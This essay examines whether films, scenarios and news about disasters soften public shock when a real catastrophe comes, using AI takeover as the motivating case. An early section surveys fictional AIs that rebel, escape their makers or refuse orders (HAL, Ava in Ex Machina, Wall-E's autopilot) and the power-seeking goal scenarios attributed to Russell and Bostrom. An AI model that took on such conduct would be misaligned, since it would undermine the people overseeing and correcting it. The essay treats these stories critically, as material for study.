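Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that humans will then have no need of each other. They hope that AI will give them power over other people, but fear that AI will turn against them. Cave and Dihal connect each hope to its fear through control. For example, a robot servant frees its owner from work as long as the owner is in charge.

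Uprising is only one of the survey's eight categories. This suggests that people have imagined much more about AI than takeover, including good futures as well as bad ones, as Grusin's definition requires. But the list of categories doesn't show how common each one is. It could be the same whether uprising appeared in twenty of the works or in two hundred.

Goode's examples suggest that the best-known stories are less varied than the whole collection. The oldest is *R.U.R.*, a 1921 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". In it, manufactured workers rebel against their masters. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL turns from an assistant into a murderer. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* (1999) returned to the collective uprising. Goode finds that in all of them a machine becomes conscious, rebels against its makers and goes beyond what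 they built it to do. He thinks mainstream science fiction has helped to entrench the idea that technology must either serve us or enslave us.

Isaac Asimov's robot stories are an exception. He wrote them partly to reassure readers that sensible engineers could prevent disaster, and he criticised what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that we will lose control of machines however carefully we build them. Goode also lists some friendly machines, including Data from *Star Trek* and the title character of *Wall-E* (2008), but *Wall-E* also contains a small takeover, in which the ship's autopilot refuses to let the captain take the ship home.

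More recent films have changed the characters more than the premise, which is still that people make something they can no longer control. In *Her* (2013), Samantha, an AI companion, outgrows the lonely man who loves her and leaves him for the company of other AIs. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava escapes from the man who built her and abandons the one who tried to rescue her. Neither machine wants to rule anyone, and both films portray their machines with some sympathy. Goode sorts the endings by whether machines rise up, run amok or lose interest in us, and all three involve this loss of control.

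These films therefore all assume that somebody builds the machine, much as the Iraq scenarios all assumed the war. I would not take the parallel too far, because Goode set out to discuss films that had made a lasting impression. Somebody who chose films about helpful robots could make the genre look much more cheerful. But the films Goode chose are also the ones most likely to have affected the public.

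An important difference between the written scenarios and the films is the machine's motive. In the films, the machine usually becomes conscious and wants something for itself, such as freedom or survival. In the kind of scenario that Grba associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it pursues a goal that people gave it, very efficiently and without regard for anything they forgot to mention. Grba attributes a different premise to Bostrom, that any intelligent being will tend to dominate, and objects that a program built to pursue one goal has no reason to adopt domination as another. This seems unfair to Bostrom. In the paperclip example, as Thelot describes it, the system seeks power only because power helps it make paperclips.

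Films and scenarios together offer a wider range of futures than films alone, but the public may not encounter that range. A person who knows AI only from films has seen many conscious machines rebel and very few obedient ones destroy the world by carrying out their instructions. If a real system caused a disaster by doing what it was told, most film-goers would know no story that resembled it.

Thelot thinks there is even less variety than this, because all of these futures retell a religious story with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, the flawed thing to be replaced is the human body, the suffering is mass unemployment, and the rescuer is the researcher who finds out how to give machines human values. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the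 world, and concludes that warnings about AI are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide to policy.

The comparison is apt in places, particularly on who gets to be saved, but it makes the field look more uniform than it is by combining two groups. Optimists expect the paradise, whereas the pessimists' scenario, in Thelot's own summary, ends with the destruction of humanity and no rescue. That leaves at least two futures, and people argue fiercely about which is more likely. The conclusion about policy does not follow either, because the age of a plot may explain why people find it gripping but is not evidence of whether the danger is real. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A warning about an asteroid would fit all the early stages of the plot even if astronomers had measured its orbit and found that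 it was going to hit us.

The stories also may not present possible futures at all. Goode notes that critics often read stories of robot rebellion as fables about the time that produced them. On this reading, *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) were about the treatment of workers, *The Terminator* was partly about the Cold War, and the machines in *The Matrix* can stand for a stifling economic system. A viewer who took *Metropolis* as a film about factories did not come away with a prediction. Goode replies that the same stories can also work as speculation about real technology, and notes that journalists often use them that way. That seems right to me, because a newspaper reader in 2018 who saw the word "Skynet" was thinking about computers, even if earlier writers like Čapek may have had factory workers in mind.

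### What the news contains, and what a count would miss

Public talk about AI outside fiction covers far more than takeover. Rehak discusses twelve recurring narratives, including the claims that AI is neutral, that it will democratise society, that it will rescue the environment and that it will put masses of people out of work. Only the last of the twelve, about utopia and dystopia, directly concerns the fate of society as a whole, though his sections on whether machines can act or decide for themselves are also relevant to takeover. Some of these narratives are decades old. Rehak quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 that every day people read that computers would soon be able to take over their jobs.

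This is evidence that forecasts about AI have circulated for decades, but it is little help in estimating how much of the news they occupy. Rehak calls his own work a spotlight rather than a systematic map. A report on AI narratives by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, based its findings on discussions at four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. Workshops are a sensible way to find out which stories worry experts, and the report was meant to help journalists, officials and others get beyond those stories. But readers can't use it to estimate how often takeover appears in articles about AI.

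A proper count would need a sample of articles and a coding scheme, which is a set of rules for classifying each one. Some articles would be hard to classify. For example, a news article about a survey in which experts predict human extinction reports a past event, but the survey's content is entirely about the future. Mentions of "Skynet" are even harder. If coders count every mention as a takeover story, they will group articles that warn of the danger with articles that ridicule the warning. They might be right to do so, since both remind readers of The Terminator, but they would have to decide before they started.

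They would also have to choose between measuring the number of takeover articles and measuring their share of AI coverage. If a newspaper ran 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 50 of them about takeover, and five years later ran 5,000, with 100 about takeover, the number would have doubled while the share fell from 5 percent to 2. The number probably matters more for Grusin's claim about low-level fear, because regular readers would come across the subject twice as often. The share is more informative for the crowding-out claim, and here it would suggest that other AI topics were getting relatively more attention.

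Even a careful count describes what editors published rather than what anyone took from it. In a list of works, *The Terminator* counts once, and so does "The Machine Stops", E. M. Forster's 1909 short story about people who depend completely on a machine that then breaks down. Forster's story describes a danger that most AI films leave out, but far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read it. Weighting each work by the size of its audience would help, although people who watch a film several times do not necessarily learn as much from each later viewing as from the first.

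Coders can also miss an article's form. In a Leonardo review of Grusin's book, Parikka stressed that premediation works more through feeling and the material presence of media than through what media represent. Two newspapers could print the same words about a forecast, one beside a small grey chart and the other beneath a picture of a metal skull with red eyes. Coders who read only the words would score the two articles identically, though Grusin would expect readers to feel quite differently about them.

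Goode suggests that fiction about AI may be cathartic, because it lets people face something unsettling and then leave it behind in the cinema. If he is right, audiences could go home calmer after watching the machines lose, and a decade with twice as many such films might be a less anxious one. Counting the films would not show whether they had made people more or less afraid.

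## Past disasters that films, exercises and news had imagined first

If the dampening claim is right, a disaster that resembles a familiar film should shock people less than one nobody had thought of. The September 11 attacks are hard to reconcile with this, because they shocked people who had watched skyscrapers burn in films for decades.

### Disaster films before September 11

People often said afterwards that the September 11 attacks had seemed "like a movie". Rickli notes in *An Event "Like a Movie"?* that they meant Hollywood disaster films in particular. She also says the phrase may have been only a figure of speech, with no bearing on how people took in what they saw. Smelik's *Mediating Memories* (2010), an essay on how media shape the memory of the attacks, mentions *The Towering Inferno* (1974), in which a skyscraper burns, as well as *Escape from New York* and the *Die Hard* films.

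According to Smelik, the philosophers Jean Baudrillard and Slavoj Žižek both thought the 9/11 attacks had fulfilled a fantasy that American popular culture had been offering for years. Žižek observed that poor people elsewhere dream of becoming rich Americans, while rich Americans have nightmares about a catastrophe that destroys them. Hollywood made money from the nightmare, but nobody meant it to come true. Žižek thought people could easily imagine such an attack but could not take in that the fantasy had become real. Baudrillard thought the fantasy was hostile to power. According to Glynn, in *9/11, Media Spectacle and Image Insurgency in a Global Visual Culture*, he connected the "countless disaster movies" with a widespread urge to reject any system that comes close to omnipotence.

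Baudrillard also suggested that the reality of the images was added to their familiar horror "like a bonus of terror". On this view, the films made the attacks more frightening, because viewers recognised the picture and then realised that it was true. This would be the opposite of dampening, though Baudrillard did not measure the effect he described.

According to Barreneche, Grusin replies that such accounts concentrate on the spectacle and the sense of unreality it produced. They leave out the particular historical moment and "the materiality or agency of mediation", or roughly, how the images reached people. Viewers in September 2001 were watching live, and neither they nor the presenters knew what would happen next. Someone watching *The Towering Inferno* has chosen to see a film, knows roughly when it will end and assumes that the actors are safe. A film could therefore have shown almost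 the same images without preparing anyone for the broadcast.

This answer defends the dampening claim against its most obvious counterexample, but only by excluding fiction from the claim. If decades of films about burning skyscrapers did not count as preparation because they were not news, then *The Terminator* does not count either. Grusin would also need a case in which scenarios presented as news did soften a later shock, and Iraq is not one. September 11 might have been even worse for a public that had never seen a disaster film, but nothing about the day itself supports that.

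Smelik's essay suggests that old films might also have helped by giving people a story to tell afterwards. The French filmmakers Gédéon and Jules Naudet were making a documentary about New York firemen when the planes struck. They were in the lobby of one tower when the other collapsed. They decided not to film burning or dead bodies, but their microphones recorded the thuds of people who had jumped, and the broadcaster CBS asked them to cut most of these from the soundtrack. They built their film, *9/11* (2002), around a trainee fireman who grows from innocence to experience. Films had been honouring firemen since 1903, so audiences already knew this story. The critic Stef Craps objected that the film replaced mass murder with comforting heroism and could even help justify revenge. Smelik disagrees, and thinks viewers needed a story they could understand in order to bear what they had seen.

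If she is right, earlier films did little to soften the shock in September 2001 but made it easier to live with in the following year. The dampening claim is about the initial shock, so tests of it should measure recovery separately. Whether films about AI could help people recover from an AI catastrophe might depend on whether the films include someone like the fireman.

Hollywood became more cautious after the September 11 attacks. Studios shelved or postponed some action films, and the first big-budget features about the attacks did not arrive until 2006. According to Grusin, journalists were showing more disasters during those same years.

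### The photographs from Abu Ghraib

In 2004 the public saw photographs that American soldiers had taken while torturing and humiliating prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. People already knew about torture elsewhere, including at the American detention camp at Guantanamo Bay, but had reacted to it more moderately. Grusin wanted to explain why the photographs drew a stronger reaction. According to the University of Maryland, he first presented his argument in a 2005 lecture in Bergamo and called a later version "Publicity, Pornography, or Everyday Media Practice?"

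Of the three, Grusin chose everyday media practice. The soldiers had taken snapshots, posted them online and shared them with friends, as people who saw the photographs in the news did with their own pictures. Grusin did not deny that the acts were horrifying, but he thought this likeness intensified the outrage. Mohr quotes his suggestion that for many people the shock lay in feeling that their own media practices "are connected in some way" with the humiliation of others. Grusin drew on the literary scholar Katherine Hayles's argument that people build many media habits into their thinking and then stop noticing them, and the photographs forced viewers to notice one of these habits.

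A simpler explanation is that Abu Ghraib had photographs. Most people knew about torture at other prisons from written reports, and a picture of a tortured man is harder to put out of mind than a written description, no matter who took the picture. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people the same photograph with different captions, one describing it as a snapshot that a soldier had sent to friends and the other as an investigator's evidence. If people found the photograph more disturbing with the snapshot caption, that would support Grusin's explanation.

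Grusin's account of Abu Ghraib conflicts with strict premediation, which relies on a familiar form to make an event less shocking. On his account, the familiar form of the photographs made the event more shocking. He can reconcile the two by saying that premediation familiarises people with the form and the event together, whereas the photographs joined a familiar form to acts that viewers had never associated with it. He would then have to accept that a familiar form does not calm people by itself.

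Many people now use a chatbot to draft letters or help with homework. On Grusin's account of Abu Ghraib, if the first sign of an AI catastrophe appeared in that same chat window, it might disturb them more than anything in *The Terminator*, because chatbots, unlike killer robots, are part of their daily lives.

### A nuclear war on television

Filmmakers and officials have imagined nuclear war many times since 1945, but it has never happened, so it cannot show whether imagining a catastrophe lessens the shock when it comes. The example is still useful for examining Grusin's other claim, that an imagined future affects people whether or not it arrives, because researchers questioned people before and after one film about it.

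The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. In the film, nuclear missiles strike Kansas City and the surrounding farmland, and a doctor, a farming family and an airman die or wait to die from the aftermath. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62 percent of those watching television at the time. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put it at over 80 million, which would still be more than a third of the country.

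The film contradicted what some officials had been telling the public. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, had claimed that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it". In the film, farmers scoff when the government tells them to scrape several inches of irradiated soil off their fields before replanting. Nicholas Meyer, the director, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars "to call Ronald Reagan a liar".

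*The Day After* does not meet Grusin's strict definition because it is a single drama, but weeks of news coverage surrounded it, much of it predicting how the film would affect its audience. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and members of an antinuclear doctors' group cleared their appointments for the following day. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that the National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents. After the broadcast, the presenter Ted Koppel reassured viewers that Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were still standing.

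The panic did not happen, and the hotlines set up for distraught viewers were mostly quiet. Some viewers left the room during the attack, and a ten-year-old girl, apparently watching unsupervised, called a Washington television station in distress, but some children asked when the scary part would start. Overpeck found that newspapers still tended to open their reports with the distraught viewers, even when the same article described just as many calm ones.

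The coverage had effectively premediated the film. The public heard for weeks about a disturbing experience and then had it, which resembles the situation Grusin describes. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues which suggested that the widespread expectation of being upset made the film more upsetting. If so, the coverage increased distress instead of dampening it. However, this is only one experiment, and Fiske also cites a study with a conflicting result.

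### What changed in the audience

Dozens of researchers studied the film's effects. In Fiske's review, the clearest effect was that people thought about nuclear war more often, though this faded after several weeks. People who had not watched the film also changed. Fiske concludes that the general media fuss, rather than the film itself, made people think about nuclear war. This supports Grusin's decision to study coverage as a whole instead of single works.

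After the broadcast, people also expected a nuclear war to be worse. Studies by Feldman and Sigelman and by Oskamp and colleagues found that people were more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care, social order and rebuilding the country. Feldman and Sigelman found that less-educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more about nuclear war. But the film mostly exaggerated existing beliefs by adding details, since most Americans had already expected a nuclear war to be horrific.

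*The Day After* did not change what viewers wanted the government to do. Fiske lists more than a dozen reports that looked for a change in views on nuclear policy, from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found one. They include Cross and Saxe's (1984) survey of a random sample of 435 Boston-area residents. Fiske explains that people's political views come largely from their social groups and lifelong values, that about three-quarters of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and that the film did not discuss policy.

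*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey that interviewed 510 people before the film and 418 after it on the evening of the broadcast. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze stayed the same, as did opinions on how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favoured President Reagan. The share of people who refused to name either him or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from nearly 47 percent to 58 percent. Antinuclear campaigners, who had called the film a $7 million advertisement for their cause, had hoped for a different result.

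Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. They found changes in how likely people thought a nuclear war was and in whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent one. Fiske had reported no effect on either. People felt less able to make a difference, thought they had less chance of surviving a war and were less keen to survive it. Schofield and Pavelchak called the reaction "depressive".

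Timing may explain part of the disagreement. By 20 November, the people in the telephone survey had already been through the weeks of controversy, so any effect of the coverage would have been present in both groups. Schofield and Pavelchak took their first measurement earlier, and many of the changes they found occurred in people who had not watched the film. Their design could detect effects of the coverage that a survey on one evening would miss. It could also detect the effects of other events in those weeks, and late 1983 was tense even without the film.

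The respondents' intentions are harder to explain. Steyaert (1985) had predicted that viewers would be less inclined to try to stop nuclear war because the film frightened them without offering a way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people did feel less effective, yet were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But people don't always act on their intentions, and Fiske found that they mostly contacted antinuclear groups for information rather than to join in.

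Fiske reports that the few who did act regularly, the antinuclear activists, thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it, though they did not expect to survive one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought a war was likely and unpreventable but survivable, and they reported little worry. This fits the suggestion that a frightening future moves people to act when they think the outcome depends on them. But campaigning may have made the activists hopeful, rather than hope leading them to campaign.

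The broader surveys fit poorly with Grusin's idea that premediation keeps people in low-level fear. In a Pittsburgh survey that Fiske describes, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, compared with about 40 percent in the 1950s. Yet most people seldom worried about it. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has a one-third chance of dying and carries on with her normal life. Powell adds that the expectation of imminent war had peaked in 1982, the year before the film, so people's fear did not simply rise with the number of frightening images. Grusin could reply that surveys measure affect poorly, and Fiske also thought researchers still needed to combine in-depth interviews with representative samples. On the evidence so far, however, forty years of imagined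 nuclear war seem to have given Americans dreadful images of it without causing much daily anxiety.

The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on policy. Reagan kept placing new missiles in Europe and wanted faster research on his planned missile defence system, and the two superpowers did not resume arms talks for more than a year. The interviewee in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* agrees that Reagan became more conciliatory from the autumn of 1983, but sees the film more as a reflection of the mood of the time. Soviet forces had shot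 down a Korean airliner that September, and in November they nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. These events could also have alarmed Reagan, so nobody can say how much the film contributed to the change.

### Covid-19 and the problem of hindsight

Grusin's 2013 list included pandemics, and by 2020 Covid-19 had spread around the world. The pandemic is an imperfect test of his theory because it developed over months, with no single moment like the collapse of the towers on September 11. Someone could have been astonished to find the schools closed without experiencing a media shock in Grusin's sense.

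Governments also prepare for pandemics through exercises, in which officials respond to an invented outbreak as if it were real. An exercise can pass Grusin's test of form more easily than a film, because the organisers can hand out mock situation reports and news bulletins. But few people outside the room see them, so an exercise could make officials less surprised while leaving the public as unprepared as before. Officials may also foresee a problem without solving it, for example if an exercise shows that hospitals would run out of masks but nobody buys more. A test of the dampening claim that uses Covid-19 should therefore distinguish between what officials foresaw, what they did about it, and how shocked the public was.

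A more general difficulty is that people usually choose these cases by looking for a film after the disaster. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant, opened in 1979, two weeks before part of a reactor core melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to Overpeck, the film became caught up in the protests against nuclear power that followed. Someone might conclude from this case that fiction prepares people to protest, but from *The Towering Inferno* that it doesn't prepare them for anything. A fairer study would take every disaster film and every disaster from a given decade, including films whose disaster never happened and disasters with no film.

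It would be hard to find a comparison group even for that study. Each disaster happens once, to a public that has mostly seen the same films, so the American reaction to September 11 can't be compared with that of a similar public unfamiliar with Hollywood films. The research on *The Day After* comes closest to having a comparison group, because millions of people did not watch the film. But they had read the newspapers, and many of them changed in the same ways as the people who had watched.

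## Studies of whether prior media exposure softens shock

Researchers have no second public to compare with the American one, but they can survey Americans soon after a catastrophe and compare the distress of people who watched live coverage of several earlier catastrophes with that of people who watched none. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues have run such surveys since 2001. Most of their results go against the claim that earlier exposure dampens shock, though they studied news of real events and most AI-takeover stories are fiction.

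Psychologists have two rival predictions about such a survey. If people habituate, their response weakens with repetition, so those who have seen more disasters should be less upset by the next one. If they sensitise, their response grows stronger and they should be more upset. *Cumulative exposure to prior collective trauma and acute stress responses* (Garfin, Holman and Silver, 2015) cites evidence for both. Stress hormones can respond less intensely when a similar stressor recurs, and researchers found little mental illness among people who had lived through repeated floods in Kentucky or repeated terrorism in Israel. But people who have been through one trauma are more likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder after another.

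Garfin and colleagues also consider an intermediate hypothesis, that moderate adversity toughens people but a lot of it wears them down. An earlier study had found this pattern for personal misfortunes. The dampening claim can be true only if habituation or this intermediate hypothesis holds for disasters that people see in the media.

### Coverage of the Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264, and police locked down parts of the city during the search for the bombers. *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the country, conducted two to four weeks after the attack. The respondents came from a survey company's randomly recruited panel, and most had described their mental health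 and television habits before the bombings.

The survey asked how often people experienced 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge or trying to avoid thoughts of the bombing. Scores could run from 30 to 180, and the average was about 43. It also asked how many hours a day people spent on coverage of the bombing in the following week, counting television, radio, print, news websites and social media. Those who reported six hours or more scored about 16 points higher than those who reported less than an hour and a half. People who had been at or near the bombing, or had someone close to them who was, scored only about 6 points higher than those who had no such connection. About 4.5 percent of the sample had high acute stress by a stricter clinical standard, but the odds were more than nine times as great in the group that followed the most coverage.

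Holman and colleagues accept the objection that frightened people watch more news, and they think the influence probably runs in both directions. But adjusting for earlier television habits and diagnosed anxiety or depression made little difference to their results. Some of the same researchers had also found that heavy viewing soon after September 11 predicted a rise in symptoms over the next three years. Other researchers found the same association during the first Covid-19 outbreak in China. In *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder*, people who spent more time on news of the virus reported more stress, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier collective traumas.

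These findings make Grusin's starting point more believable, since people can apparently be shaken by a catastrophe they have seen only on a screen. But these viewers were watching the event itself or replays of it, whereas the claim that media exposure dampens shock is about what people had seen before the event.

### People who had watched earlier disasters live

Garfin and colleagues used the Boston and New York parts of the same survey, covering 1,787 people, to examine earlier exposure. Respondents said whether they or someone close to them had been present at the September 11 attacks, Superstorm Sandy in 2012 or the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School that December. They also said whether they had followed each event live on television, radio or online streaming. About three-quarters had followed September 11 live, and roughly half had followed Sandy Hook live.

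The more of these disasters people had experienced, in person or live through the media, the more stress they reported after the marathon bombing. This held after the researchers adjusted for mental health history, closeness to the bombing and demographics. They also looked for the compromise pattern and found no sign of it. New Yorkers, many of whom had been through both September 11 and Sandy, had an average stress score of 45.1, compared with 44.7 for Bostonians, whose own city had just been attacked. Garfin and colleagues concluded that earlier disasters had probably sensitised people.

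This is the most direct test of prior media exposure in the group's work, and it supports sensitisation, but I have two doubts about it. People reported their earlier viewing after the bombing, when those who were already upset might have recalled September 11 more readily. The analysis also did not adjust for how much coverage of the bombing each person had followed. People who watched earlier disasters live probably watched more of the bombing coverage too, which could explain their extra stress without any sensitisation. Holman and colleagues did adjust for hours of bombing coverage in their larger sample, where people who had watched Sandy Hook live scored less than half a point higher than people who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

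Even that weaker result does not support the dampening claim, because people who had watched Sandy Hook live were not calmer. Grusin would probably say that he never expected them to be. Anyone who watched September 11 live had already suffered the media shock that premediation is supposed to prevent, and his remedy was a steady supply of imagined disasters, not more real ones. To test it, researchers would have to measure the low-level fear that imagined disasters produce and see how people with that fear cope when a real one happens.

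### Worry before the next attack

A longer study came close to doing this. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, followed members of the same national panel for three years. They surveyed people after the marathon bombing, then again at six months and two years. They began a fourth survey in June 2016, five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida. They analysed responses from 4,165 people who had answered at least two of the four surveys.

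People who had followed more coverage of the marathon bombing had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later. Those with more symptoms worried more about terrorism, violence, natural disasters and money two years after the bombing. People who worried more then followed more coverage of the Orlando shooting and reported more acute stress. Stress after the shooting correlated more strongly with worry in 2015 (0.48) than with hours of marathon coverage in 2013 (0.24). Thompson and colleagues' analysis suggests that the early coverage was linked to later worry mainly through the post-traumatic stress symptoms.

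The worry in this study resembles the feeling that Grusin thinks the media maintain, since it was mild (averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5) and concerned events that had not happened. People who worried more were more distressed by the Orlando shooting, whereas they should have been less distressed if worry protected them from shock. The pattern held after adjustment for diagnosed anxiety and depression and for violence people had suffered themselves. Some people may react strongly to everything, including survey questions, and adjusting for diagnoses would not fully account for that. But these figures offer little or no support for the dampening claim.

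Grusin's best defence is that he was describing a whole public, whereas these studies compare its members. If the news since 2001 had made every American a little harder to shock, anxious people would still be more upset than calm ones, and a survey could not detect that both were less upset than they would otherwise have been. Distress was low overall after the marathon bombing and had been higher after September 11. *It matters what you see*, a later review (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), reports that 17 percent of Americans living outside New York City had symptoms of acute stress soon after the 2001 attacks. But those attacks killed almost 3,000 people and the Boston bombs killed three, which is enough to explain the difference in distress without premediation.

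### A hurricane that everyone saw coming

Hurricane Irma let the group question people before a disaster as well as after it. In September 2017 the storm was heading for Florida on an uncertain path that at one point threatened the entire state. News channels covered its approach around the clock, showing reporters standing in the wind and warning of "a catastrophic hit". Grusin had described similar coverage of Hurricane Sandy as premediation.

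Thompson, Holman and Silver (2019), in *Media Coverage, Forecasted Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms, and Psychological Responses*, began their survey on the evening of 8 September, less than two days before Hurricane Irma reached the Florida mainland. They asked respondents how often they expected to have each of five stress symptoms a week or two later. About a month after the storm, they asked how often respondents had had those symptoms. They also asked about general distress, trouble coping with work and social life, and worry about the future. In all, 1,478 Floridians completed both surveys.

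People who had expected more distress later felt worse. The researchers combined the four measures from the second survey into a single score, which was 0.44 standard deviations worse for each additional standard deviation of expected distress. Following more coverage went with a further 0.21, and being directly affected by the storm (by staying put under an evacuation order, for example, or having a damaged home) with 0.13. People who expected more distress also followed more coverage, but this accounted for only a small part of the link between expected and actual distress.

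On average, people expected symptoms of about 1.8 on a five-point scale, but a month later reported about 1.5. A supporter of Grusin could argue that bracing for the worst had softened the shock. The gap could also have arisen because Irma had weakened by the time it reached the mainland, or because people generally overestimate how long they will feel bad after a misfortune, even one they had no warning of. The people who expected the most symptoms also reported the most, though they may simply have predicted their own reactions accurately.

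The study lacks the evidence needed to test the dampening claim because Thompson and colleagues asked about media use only in the second survey, and the question covered "the days during and following" the hurricanes. They therefore could not separate people who had followed coverage as the storm approached from people who had turned on the television afterwards to see the damage. Future studies using this design should ask about advance coverage in the first survey, before the storm can change how people remember it.

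Asking people to imagine their own distress is also a mild form of premediation, so the first survey might have changed how they later felt. Thompson and colleagues compared their respondents with people who had answered only the second survey and found no difference. However, that comparison group had only 40 people, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

### Horror fans during Covid-19

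The best-known evidence that prior media exposure dampens shock comes from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic practice*, surveyed 310 people about the films they watched and how they were coping. They were testing the idea that frightening fiction is a simulation in which people can safely explore a dangerous world and learn how to behave in it. In their summary of the results, horror fans reported less psychological distress than other people, and fans of "prepper" films, such as stories about the end of civilisation, reported being better prepared.

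Lower distress and better preparedness are different benefits, and only lower distress bears directly on the claim that prior media exposure softens shock. Someone who has watched many films about social collapse may have stocked up on food and still be terrified when the shops close.

Scrivner and colleagues suspect that horror fans have had more practice at managing fear. In an interview quoted in PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, Scrivner called this speculation and said he was planning a further study of the mechanism. If the explanation is right, AI-takeover stories would do no more than other frightening stories to keep people calm in an AI catastrophe, since a film about a haunted house offers as much practice at being frightened as a film about killer robots, perhaps more. Premediation, by contrast, depends on people having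 seen something like the event.

Horror fans' resilience may also reflect their temperament. The 2024 review by Holman and colleagues cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, on who enjoys frightening and violent media. Men enjoyed it more, and so did people with less empathy, more aggression and a greater appetite for strong sensations. People who are less troubled by others' suffering might stay in fairly good spirits during a pandemic whether or not they watch horror films. Scrivner and colleagues adjusted for general personality traits when they related film viewing to resilience, which makes temperament a less likely explanation, though broad traits may not fully capture empathy or thrill-seeking. They also measured morbid curiosity, an interest in unpleasant and dangerous things, and found that morbidly curious people showed more "positive resilience" during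 the pandemic.

Differences in who chooses to watch what could produce both sets of findings. Holman and colleagues suspect that fear draws people to footage of real violence. In a survey by Holman and others, Americans who had watched videos of the terrorist group ISIS beheading hostages in 2014 were more afraid of future terrorism than those who had not, and had more often experienced violence themselves. Anxious people may therefore seek out disaster news while calm people choose horror films, which would make news appear to sensitise its viewers and horror films appear to toughen theirs, even if neither had any effect.

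Another difficulty is that many people watched *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus, after the pandemic had begun. *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a theoretical paper on horror, points out that it became one of the most rented films of 2020. In *Catharsis Through Cinema*, a set of interviews with Italians who watched such films during the pandemic, a woman called Francesca recalled scenes that "seemed exactly what we were living". Some interviewees had wanted to understand what was happening to them. Watching may have comforted them, but it was the opposite of premediation, because the pandemic had prepared them for the films.

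A study of AI could avoid most of these problems by starting before a serious AI incident. Researchers would ask the members of a standing panel which AI stories they had seen, whether they had found them believable and how uneasy they felt about AI, and would also measure their temperament. They would repeat the questions every year and survey the same people again within days of an incident. This would not show cause and effect as firmly as an experiment, but it would record people's media exposure and temperament before the incident.

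### From real violence to imagined machines

Holman and colleagues warn against equating fictional and real violence. Films are made to entertain, and viewers know that nobody was hurt and can think about the make-up if a scene becomes too much. In one experiment they describe, some people were told that gory photographs were real, while others saw the same photographs with false Hollywood copyright notices. Men rated the photographs less negatively when they believed the images were fake, but women rated them equally negatively either way. The experiment measured opinions of the photographs, not distress after seeing them, and the participants were a small group of students.

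The difference between fact and fiction weakens both the argument that films about AI sensitise people to a real catastrophe and the argument that they prepare people for one. If knowing that a film is invented protects its viewers, *The Terminator* is unlikely to sensitise anyone in the way that September 11 may have done. But the same knowledge may stop the film from preparing them, since they have practised being frightened only when they could remind themselves that the danger wasn't real.

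Unlike someone watching a film, a person who reads that experts see a real chance of human extinction, and believes them, can't take comfort in knowing that the threat is fictional. That reader is in much the same position as the panel members who worried about terrorism in 2015, and if their experience is any guide, the worry will not make a later catastrophe easier to bear. The findings on worry may therefore apply better to people who follow the debate about AI risk than to people who watch films about robots, although the 2015 questions did not mention AI.

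The effect of past disasters may also depend on how closely the new one resembles them. In the Boston survey, people with direct experience of September 11 or Sandy Hook reported more stress after the bombing, but people who had been through Superstorm Sandy did not. Holman and colleagues think this may be because the bombing, like the attacks and the shooting, was deliberate violence. If so, an AI catastrophe that looked like an attack might be hardest on people who had lived through a real attack, whatever films they had seen. A catastrophe that looked like a long power cut might not remind them of that attack at all.

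## Surveys and experiments on how AI stories shape expectations

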